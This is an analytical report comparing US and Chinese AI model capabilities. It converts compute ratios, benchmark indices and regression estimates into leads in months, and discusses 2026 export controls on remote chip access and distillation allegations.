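The leader is no further ahead in capability in any of these cases. Both sides need more time to make the same progress. A lead in months is therefore a poor measure of how well a policy works during a slowdown, because the lead could triple while the capability gap stayed the same.

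On the day raw compute growth falls from 4.2x to 1.4x, the catch-up time jumps from 11 months to 19, but the look-back lead is still 11 months. A year later the look-back lead is 16 months, and it reaches 19 seven months after that.

There was no sign of such a slowdown by late 2026. Epoch AI puts annual growth in training compute at 5x, well above the 3.3x Scharre assumed.

### Whether better methods depend on more compute

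A slowdown could bring a lead of 19 months or 37, depending on how slower compute growth affects algorithmic progress. Scharre considers two possibilities. Researchers who can't get more compute might work harder on algorithms, which would speed up algorithmic progress. But they may have made much of their recent progress because growing compute let them test ideas quickly, in which case slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too.

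Some training methods work better at large scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) separates methods that bring similar gains at any scale from those that help mainly when developers have a lot of compute. It puts the Transformer in the second group, with a 20 to 50x reduction in the compute needed for the same performance. Mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text, are also in that group, with a reduction of about 7x. Rotary embeddings, which help a model track word positions, bring similar gains at any scale.

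Sanderson and colleagues then trained small language models at two sizes. The methods they had classed as independent of scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5x. The scale-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. These results fit the classification, but the models were far smaller than frontier models. The 3.5x is also the total from several methods developed over years, so it is weak evidence about annual progress.

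DeepSeek-V3 is a more realistic test. DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made with slower connections between chips to comply with earlier export rules. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about the same or worse. The elevenfold difference is as large as the entire CNAS penalty. However, part of it came from DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, which Sanderson and colleagues count among the methods that need scale, and some observers doubt the reported hours.

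Discovering a method can also take more compute than using it. A follower might copy a method that works on small clusters even if its inventors needed thousands of experiments to discover it. Sanderson and colleagues mainly measure how much using a method depends on compute, while a global slowdown in compute would affect both use and discovery.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the second kind. In their model, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and compute is the only thing that limits them:

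growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For A to grow at a constant rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. This gives

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E

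If the compute for experiments doubles half as often, algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles half as often too. Growth in training compute slows as well, so progress in time horizon is also half as fast.

Applying this to the slowdown above gives an even longer lead. A drop in compute growth from 4.2x to 1.4x a year cuts the number of doublings per year by about three quarters. If algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, it falls from 3x a year to 1.3x, and a compute ratio of 10 corresponds to a lead of nearly four years.

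That is probably too pessimistic, because the model leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add staff numbers, which have grown 1.6x a year at OpenAI, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. The change is small, but it would be larger if AI systems could do the work of many more researchers.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether time horizon rises as a power of training compute when methods stay the same. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found a good fit, with some levelling off at the top. This supports their assumption about training compute, but they didn't test the equation for A, which links experiments to algorithms.

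### Time horizons under slower compute growth

To forecast time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed how much compute OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025. For the years up to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information. Under those projections, compute grows at about its past pace until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that.

On the old trend, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks by 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. An 80% success rate on the same tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because most of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

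The delays get longer if returns to compute diminish, and the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data may be a sign that they do. When Whitfill and colleagues included it, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

Their estimates also imply a lead in time. Ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, which is 1.5 doublings. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so a follower with a tenth of the compute and the same methods would be about 11 months behind. The formula for effective compute gives the same result. If the doubling time rose to 14 months, the same follower would be 21 months behind.

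The two calculations have similar inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Whitfill and colleagues infer from the same data that algorithmic progress is 3.5x a year, close to the 3x used above. Their 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x.

Researchers at METR, the nonprofit that developed the time-horizon measure, expected a milder slowdown. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they predicted that limits on compute would somewhat slow the growth of time horizons, but that more investment in algorithms would partly compensate. They also thought AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, well before the month-long milestone. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues applies only as long as compute, rather than research labour, limits progress, so their date of 2033 is best read as a forecast that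 assumes little automation of research.

### The projection in late 2026

Scharre's projection implied a Chinese delay of about two years by November 2026. The measured lag has averaged seven months since 2023. This doesn't refute the projection, because its main condition was never met. Chinese developers had legally bought about 100,000 A800s and H800s before the US banned their export to China in October 2023, and they could still rent newer chips abroad.

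The price penalty in 2025 was also much smaller than the fivefold penalty Scharre had projected. AI Futures Project estimates it was about 60%. At Scharre's rate of algorithmic progress, better methods make up for a 60% penalty in about six months, which is close to the measured lag. The match may be a coincidence, since Chinese companies also spend less on chips and train on the outputs of American models.

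Scharre had warned that export controls would need to cover large-scale smuggling and rented computing outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the rentals. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant compute to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. They also need a licence to ship the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will end up elsewhere, unless the recipient has a US parent company. Data centres that run commercial recommender systems for Chinese companies, such as those of online shops, are exempt from the remote-access requirement.

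The threshold is low. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts it at the equivalent of about 750 H100s or 330 B200s per data centre. In 100 days at 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit also applies to the combined compute of linked data centres, so operators can't easily avoid it by splitting a cluster.

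The rule won't necessarily cut off existing rentals at once. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they don't, they risk restrictions on future chip exports. The rule may still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and the US has expanded its chip controls unevenly since 2022.

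Chinese developers already expect delays. Z.AI (Zhipu) planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 and then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. The compute restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Moonshot's Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027 if the company loses all its overseas compute, according to KIberblick. Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly crucial to developing K4's predecessor, Kimi K3.

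Moonshot was short of compute well before the new rule. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that the company had stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscribers because demand had outgrown its capacity. The shortage was in compute for serving users, but chips used for that are not available for training or experiments.

A single late release would not bring Moonshot's lag close to the CNAS figure. If Moonshot was seven months behind and released Kimi K4 six months late, with no improvement from the extra time, its lag would be 13 months. If it instead took twice as long to develop each generation while American developers kept their pace, its lag would grow by six months a year and reach two years in the second half of 2029.

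It will be hard to attribute any such delay to chips alone. A source in The Business Times said that better safeguards against distillation had also held up GLM-5.5, and the CNAS projection doesn't include distillation. Better methods may offset part of the loss, as Scharre expected. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If Chinese developers keep finding savings of that size with less compute, the rule will delay them by less than the CNAS projection suggests. Their releases in 2027 will provide the first real evidence of how long the delay is.

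## The measured gap between US and Chinese models

Chinese models lag US models by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index compares models directly, without relying on chip estimates, so it can be used to check conversions from compute. The conversion can also be reversed to find the compute ratio that would produce a given lag in months.

### How the ECI compares models

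The ECI links many benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

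The researchers estimated all these values together, adjusting them until the curves fit 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks as closely as possible. A model that scores 60% on a test most others fail therefore ranks above a model that scores 60% on an easy test, even if the two models have no benchmark in common. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, yet estimated capability rises roughly linearly with both time and the logarithm of training compute.

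The scale has no natural zero or unit. If every capability and difficulty doubled and every slope halved, the predicted scores would be the same. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ECI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, which makes one original unit worth about 24 points.

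To isolate the effect of compute, the researchers compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, since models in one family share data and methods and differ mainly in size. The average slope, the 0.168 units mentioned earlier, equals 4 ECI points per unit of ln(compute). Ten times the compute therefore adds about 9 ECI points, close to the 10 points on the imaginary scale used earlier. But the slopes for the three families were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, so a tenfold increase could add anywhere from 7 to 11 points.

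The paper's estimate of algorithmic progress, 6x a year, also depends on this slope. The slopes for the two older Llama families give 4x to 5x, and the slope for Llama 3.1 gives 20x. The central estimate is 9x for the models with the best methods for their compute, rather than the most capable ones. The researchers left distilled models out of this calculation because a distilled model's own training compute doesn't account for all of its ability.

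Capability varies by task, so no single number fully describes it. Claude models do better than the fitted curve predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the ECI down by subject. OpenAI's Astra led overall with 166 points, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of it in software engineering.

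### From points to months

According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures are look-back leads, not catch-up times.

A gap in points can be turned into months with the frontier's rate of progress. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had 152.03 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.60. The frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, as Epoch AI found. This gives

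(152.03 − 144.60) / 14 = 0.53 years, or about 6.4 months

The release dates give a slightly longer lag. OpenAI's o4-mini, with 144.92 points, came out in April 2025, seven and a half months before DeepSeek-V3.2. Both countries also had higher-scoring models than the two from December. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 153.99 points and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145.28, a difference of 8.7 points, or 7.5 months.

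These figures are imprecise. Epoch AI gives a range of 149 to 157 points for GPT-5.2 and 141 to 147 for DeepSeek-V3.2. If the two errors are independent, the gap could be 3 to 14 points, which is equivalent to a lead of 3 to 12 months.

The lag in months depends just as much on the rate of progress. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same 7.4-point gap would be a lag of 15 months. According to Epoch AI, the frontier's growth sped up by 90% in April 2024. A gap of a given size therefore equaled almost twice as many months in 2023 as in 2025, and the seven-month average mixes the two periods.

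The American frontier has since reached 174 points, a record Claude Fable 5.2 set on 9 November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Fable 5.2 scored 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released almost exactly a year before, so the frontier rose much faster than its trend of 14 points a year.

A five-point jump like this adds over four months to a lag calculated at 14 points a year. But it didn't change the look-back lead on 9 November, because the date when American models had passed the best Chinese score stayed the same.

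Epoch AI's comparison of closed and open-weight models is a useful proxy for the gap between US and Chinese models in 2026. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, though some Chinese models, such as Qwen3-Max, are closed. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models in early 2026 were on average 8 points and four months behind the closed frontier. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The measured lag was shorter because American developers had gained those 8 points unusually quickly.

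Epoch AI also revises the scores. It first gave Astra 166 points but had raised this to 169 by November, a difference equal to two and a half months of progress at the trend rate. In November it adopted a Bayesian version of the method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. The new version's results depend on where it caps perfect scores, a weakness that Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The method needs a cap because an S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would otherwise imply unlimited capability.

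### Why other measures disagree

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's method resembles the ECI's, but it works with individual tasks and gives equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 13 times DeepSeek's.

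DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The six-month difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and V4 did badly on the two that developers couldn't easily prepare for because the tasks weren't public.

DeepSeek V4 did much better on public mathematics competitions than on tests of hacking, software and abstract reasoning. It averaged 96% on three competitions, compared with 98% for GPT-5.5. On three tests covering the other subjects, it averaged 41%, compared with 76% for GPT-5.5. The small gap on the competitions doesn't show that the models are equally good at mathematics, because both scores are too close to 100% to reveal a difference in ability.

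This makes percentage gaps hard to interpret. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the US lead at about 3% in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure was 6%, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index put the lead at 2.7% as of March.

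A percentage gap also depends on where the scale has its zero. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 5% below GPT-5.2. On the original scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the same gap is 11%. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 was 37% below GPT-5.5, and the lag was eight months. Converting a 3% lead into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score on that measure has been rising.

Competition also tends to bring developers closer together on popular rankings. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who invest in different skills to win head-to-head comparisons. In the model, when extra investment brings diminishing returns, followers can catch up fastest where they are furthest behind. Data from LM Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, fit this pattern. The top of the ranking became more crowded, but developers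 kept their particular strengths. Two models with almost the same ranking can therefore perform very differently on a task that few users try.

Assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K3 differ widely. When it came out in July 2026, only two very recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked above it on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate that Chinese models lag by six to eight months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the new gap at a couple of weeks.

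CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model, Kimi K3, on hacking that month. It scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The Decoder reported that the American models built full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 built none.

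Even in hacking, though, the lag isn't very long. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it attacked three simulated networks about as well as an Anthropic model from June. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a lag of 93 days on one general index, but puts the model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index.

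Expert estimates cover much the same range. Wang's estimate of six to nine months, in Freedom Frequency, is close to CAISI's result. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put the lag at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. A Mozilla report put it at four months for open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. CNAS now estimates 3 to 12 months, according to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation of the CNAS report.

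The estimates of two or three months mostly come from comparing a new Chinese model with the American models it matches on public tests. The longer estimates come from broader tests, some of them secret. The best-supported estimates for general capability are seven months, from the ECI, and eight months, from CAISI. The open-weight figures suggest that the lag was shorter for parts of 2026.

### The compute ratio behind a seven-month lag

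If both countries use the same methods, a lag implies a particular ratio of effective compute:

implied ratio = (annual growth of effective compute)^(lag in years)

At 12.6x annual growth, a seven-month gap corresponds to a ratio of 12.6^(7/12), or about 4.4. Pilz and Khan project that the United States will have 8 to 10 times as much compute as China at the end of 2026. The American advantage in models therefore seems smaller than the projected advantage in compute, by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

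Converting months back into a ratio is much less reliable, because it magnifies errors. The table shows the implied ratio for the ECI's shortest, average and longest lags and for CAISI's eight-month lag.

| Lag | 12.6x growth a year | 15x | 30x | 50x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 7 months | 4.4 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| 8 months | 5.4 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| 14 months | 19 | 24 | 53 | 96 |

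There is no shortfall if effective compute grows 50x a year, the rate given by combining Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress with its figure for raw compute. The ECI also points to growth faster than 12.6x a year. If the frontier rises 14 points a year and each unit of ln(compute) is worth 4 points, effective compute must be growing about 33x a year. At that rate, a seven-month gap implies an effective compute ratio of 7.7.

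The dates don't match either. The average lag covers models from 2023 to 2025, while the ratio of 8 to 10 is for the end of 2026. IFP's estimate for October 2025 was about 5 to 1, which is close to 4.4. But the mismatch can't explain the results from 2026, because the American compute advantage has grown since 2025 and the lag hasn't clearly grown with it.

Some of the shortfall probably comes from comparing the compute of countries, when individual companies train the models. Parrack's ratio between two leading labs was only 3.5 to 1. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Qwen3-Max with 1.5 × 10²⁵, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. At 4 points per unit of ln(compute), that ratio should produce a gap of 5.9 points, and the actual gap was 4.7. Both compute figures are speculative, but the difference in training compute explains the gap between these two models well.

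Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute. At that ratio, it should have been 11 points behind GPT-5, but it was only 5 behind. Moonshot apparently got four to five times as much out of its compute as OpenAI did. Its model came out three months later, but at 3x annual algorithmic progress, that explains a factor of only 1.3.

Distillation could explain much of the rest. When a Chinese developer trains a model on Claude's answers, the model benefits from compute that Anthropic paid for. Inferring a compute ratio from the models' performance wrongly attributes this benefit to Chinese compute or efficiency. If distillation made Chinese training 2.3 times as efficient, that would explain the whole difference between 10 and 4.4. Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold gain is at least that large.

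Three US agencies, including the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of this practice in September 2026. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, the agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and four others had bought American AI subscriptions in bulk since 2024 and trained on the outputs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Even if they are true, they don't show how much the outputs improved the Chinese models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general tests. That would make sense if Moonshot had few American examples of hacking to train on, but putting less effort into hacking would produce the same result.

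The other common explanation is that scarce chips forced Chinese developers to be efficient. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had cut the calculations in attention by a factor of about ten. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to all the others, and it takes a lot of compute on long texts. Because the reduction applies to only one part of the model, total compute falls by a smaller factor. The reduction also narrows the gap only while American labs don't use the same method.

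CAISI's cost comparison is consistent with a modest advantage. Depending on the benchmark, DeepSeek V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability. These are prices for answering questions, which developers may set below cost, so they are weak evidence about training efficiency.

Tuning models to well-known benchmarks affects this calculation less than the difference between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's of eight might suggest. The ECI doesn't rely on a developer's own selection of tests, and its average lag is seven months, only one month shorter than CAISI's. Using eight months raises the implied ratio from 4.4 to 5.4, less than a third of the way to 8.

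Unreleased American models could matter more. A 2026 forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, puts the true gap at about six months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, two months before Moonshot's slightly higher-scoring Kimi K2.6 in April. But the post notes that Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model internally in February, and that Moonshot had probably released Kimi K2.6 within weeks of finishing it.

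At 12.6x growth, each additional month of lag multiplies the implied ratio by about 1.24. If American labs held finished models for three months longer than Chinese labs did, the real lag would be ten months and the implied ratio 8.3. A delay that long is plausible for Mythos but seems too long as an average for 2023 to 2025, because competition among American developers gave them good reason to release new models quickly.

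Concentration and distillation are the most convincing of these explanations, and they lead to different forecasts. If the relevant ratio is the one between leading labs, the lag should stay near six months unless that ratio changes. If distillation has been hiding a tenfold compute disadvantage, blocking it should eventually lengthen the lag to about 11 months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. At 12.6x annual growth, nine months corresponds to a compute ratio of 6.7.

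## Regressing benchmark scores on training compute

The efficiency of Chinese developers could explain why their models lag by less than the compute ratio predicts. A regression can test this by estimating how much of a model's score comes from compute and how much from its developer's methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted such a regression to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

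The three MIT researchers measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that offers up to ten answers per question. They calculated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. Their equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. Random guessing earns about 10% on this test, so the correction sets 10% to zero and lowers DeepSeek-V3's 75.9% to 73.2%. The left side of the equation is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at a score of 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%. Log-odds have no upper limit, so they can keep rising with compute even when the percentage is close to 100% and has little room to rise.

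β₀ is a constant, C is training compute, and each tenfold increase in C adds β to the log-odds. Models are grouped into three release periods, and the period effect δ is the same for all models in a period, so it captures progress that developers share. The developer effect ν captures what one company does better or worse than others with the same compute. The model effect ε is the remainder, which includes specialisation, luck and errors in the data.

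### From compute to scores

Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.789, or 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1. With ten times the compute, its odds rise to 2.2 to 1, or 69%. A model that scores 80% goes from 4 to 1 to 8.8 to 1, or 90%. Three times the compute adds 0.789 × log₁₀(3) = 0.376 to the log-odds, which takes a model from 50% to 59%.

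The slope is smaller for large models. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers at the median training compute, and in the upper half the slope was only 0.467 per tenfold increase in compute. The table shows the scores that each slope predicts.

| Compute ratio | From 50%, all models | From 80%, all models | From 50%, large models | From 80%, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
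| 3 | 59% | 85% | 56% | 83% |
| 10 | 69% | 90% | 61% | 86% |
| 100 | 83% | 95% | 72% | 91% |

The large-model columns are closer to the case of two leading labs, but they rest on only 61 models. The flatter slope may mean that returns to compute fall at large scale. Errors in the compute figures would also flatten it, and the largest errors are probably in the figures for big closed models, whose sizes are unpublished. Even the slope for all models has a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 1.17, so ten times the compute could take a model from 50% to anywhere between 60% and 76%.

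### From log-odds to compute multipliers

The same slope converts any other effect into compute. If better methods add δ to the log-odds, the equivalent compute multiplier M is the one for which β × log₁₀(M) equals δ. This gives

M = 10^(δ / β)

Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first period with the same compute and developer. Dividing 0.692 by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result gives 7.5, so shared progress raised scores as much as using 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the annual rate is roughly 3.5x, close to the 3x used in earlier sections.

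However, all of the measured gain came between the first and middle periods. The effect for the middle period, which began in October 2023, was already 0.702.

Developer effects convert in the same way. The first column of multipliers below compares each developer with a baseline group of small developers. The second uses only the 61 large models and compares each developer with Meta.

| Developer | Country | Relative to small developers, all models | Relative to Meta, large models |
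|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3x | 7x |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 7x | 1.3x |
| 01-AI | China | 23x | 4x |
| Meta | US | 5x | 1x |
| Google | US | 6x | 8x |
| Anthropic | US | 9x | 18x |
| OpenAI | US | 10x | 31x |
| xAI | US | 13x | 52x |
| Microsoft | US | 60.5x | 10x |
| Nvidia | US | 61x | not available |

These multipliers are unstable. DeepSeek appears half as efficient as Meta across all models but seven times as efficient among large ones. The 95% interval for OpenAI's 10x multiplier runs from 0.2x to about 550x, even if the slope is exactly right.

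Models from a single developer also vary widely in compute efficiency. After removing the developer and period effects, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile was still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the spread was 186x, and shared progress was 11x instead of 7.5x. Some developers probably trained specifically for mathematics.

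### Chinese and American developers

Mertens and colleagues don't estimate an effect for each country, but the multipliers for all models allow a rough comparison. The geometric mean is 7x for the three Chinese developers and 14x for the seven American ones. Without Microsoft and Nvidia, whose high multipliers have a special explanation, the American mean falls to 8x. On these numbers, it isn't clear whether Chinese or American developers are more efficient.

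An error in DeepSeek's compute could reverse even that weak result. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, as DeepSeek (2024) explains. The compute depends on the parameters in use, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Mertens and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek's model at 10^25.8 operations, or about 6 × 10²⁵, which is what the formula gives if all 671 billion parameters are counted. The chips could not have performed that many operations. DeepSeek reports 2.8 million H800 hours, which even at the chip's peak 8-bit speed comes to only about 2 × 10²⁵.

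The study therefore overstates the model's compute 18-fold and makes DeepSeek look much less efficient than it was. If the same correction applied to every DeepSeek model in the data, the company's multiplier would rise from 2.3x to about 41x and the Chinese mean from 7x to 19x. These are upper limits, because some of DeepSeek's models use all their parameters for every token. Some closed American models probably need a similar correction. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used size estimates from *Models Table*, a list on LifeArchitect.ai that also counts total parameters for mixture-of-experts models.

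Epoch AI has run a similar calculation in reverse. It fitted S-shaped curves to benchmark scores and compute, then used them to infer the compute of models for which it already knew the true figure. If the inferred figure is too high, the model performed better than its compute would predict. The inferred figure was 4.6 times the true one for DeepSeek-V2, 1.9 times for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, 1.1 times for Qwen2, and between 0.5 and 3.2 times for Meta's Llama 3 models. This calculation uses a realistic compute figure for DeepSeek, and it ranks DeepSeek as the most efficient of the three developers. But its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so it doesn't establish a difference between the countries either.

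Returns to additional compute also look similar in both countries. Whitfill and colleagues related time horizon to compute using a single slope for the American Llama 3.1 family and the Chinese Qwen 2.5 family, and it fitted both well. Their equation gives each family its own starting level, so it can't show which was more efficient.

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, both reasoning models, fit the idea of a Chinese advantage better. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. DeepSeek-R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks with an estimated tenth of the compute. But part of that saving came from OpenAI having already released o1 and shown that the approach worked.

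### Borrowed compute and practice questions

Microsoft and Nvidia owe much of their apparent efficiency to larger models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, and the formula leaves out the compute used to train those models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left on about 94 billion tokens. Six times 4 billion times 94 billion is about 10^21.4, the figure that Mertens and colleagues give for Minitron's compute. So they counted the retraining but not the training of the original model, which had taken about 300 times as much compute.

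This undermines one of the study's main results. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for a Google model to 10^21.4 for Minitron. Counting the compute used to train Minitron's parent model raises its total to about 10^23.9, more than the Google model used. The drop shows how little compute a developer needs to produce a small model once it has a large one, but it is weak evidence of how much a developer without a large model would need.

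Training on material similar to a benchmark can also look like an improvement in methods. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. With the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then trained all 56 models on the same material, which was similar to the tests but didn't contain their questions. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests.

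The older models had mostly lacked familiarity with the type of question. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no advantage until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The practice material also removed much of the difference between model families, which suggests that some developer effects come from preparing models for tests.

MMLU-Pro is also a multiple-choice test, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same problem there. The whole 7.5x gain in the MIT study appeared in its middle period, which began just before their cut-off of November 2023. Better preparation for this kind of test may therefore explain much of that gain, though probably not all of it, since the experiment covered only models with up to 70 billion parameters and equalised only one sort of training.

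The baseline for the developer effects is also unusual. Most of the data come from a public leaderboard where anyone could submit a model. Mertens and colleagues traced 770 of its entries to 211 base models. Many small developers had only adjusted a model that a larger company had trained. A multiplier relative to this group therefore doesn't compare Microsoft with companies that trained their own models from scratch.

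Large differences in efficiency can still be real. In September 2026, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reported that the company had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. At the MIT slope, a factor of 50 in compute adds 1.34 to the log-odds, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 79%. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, which predicted text better than any public open-weight base model. So a developer with better methods still gains from more compute.

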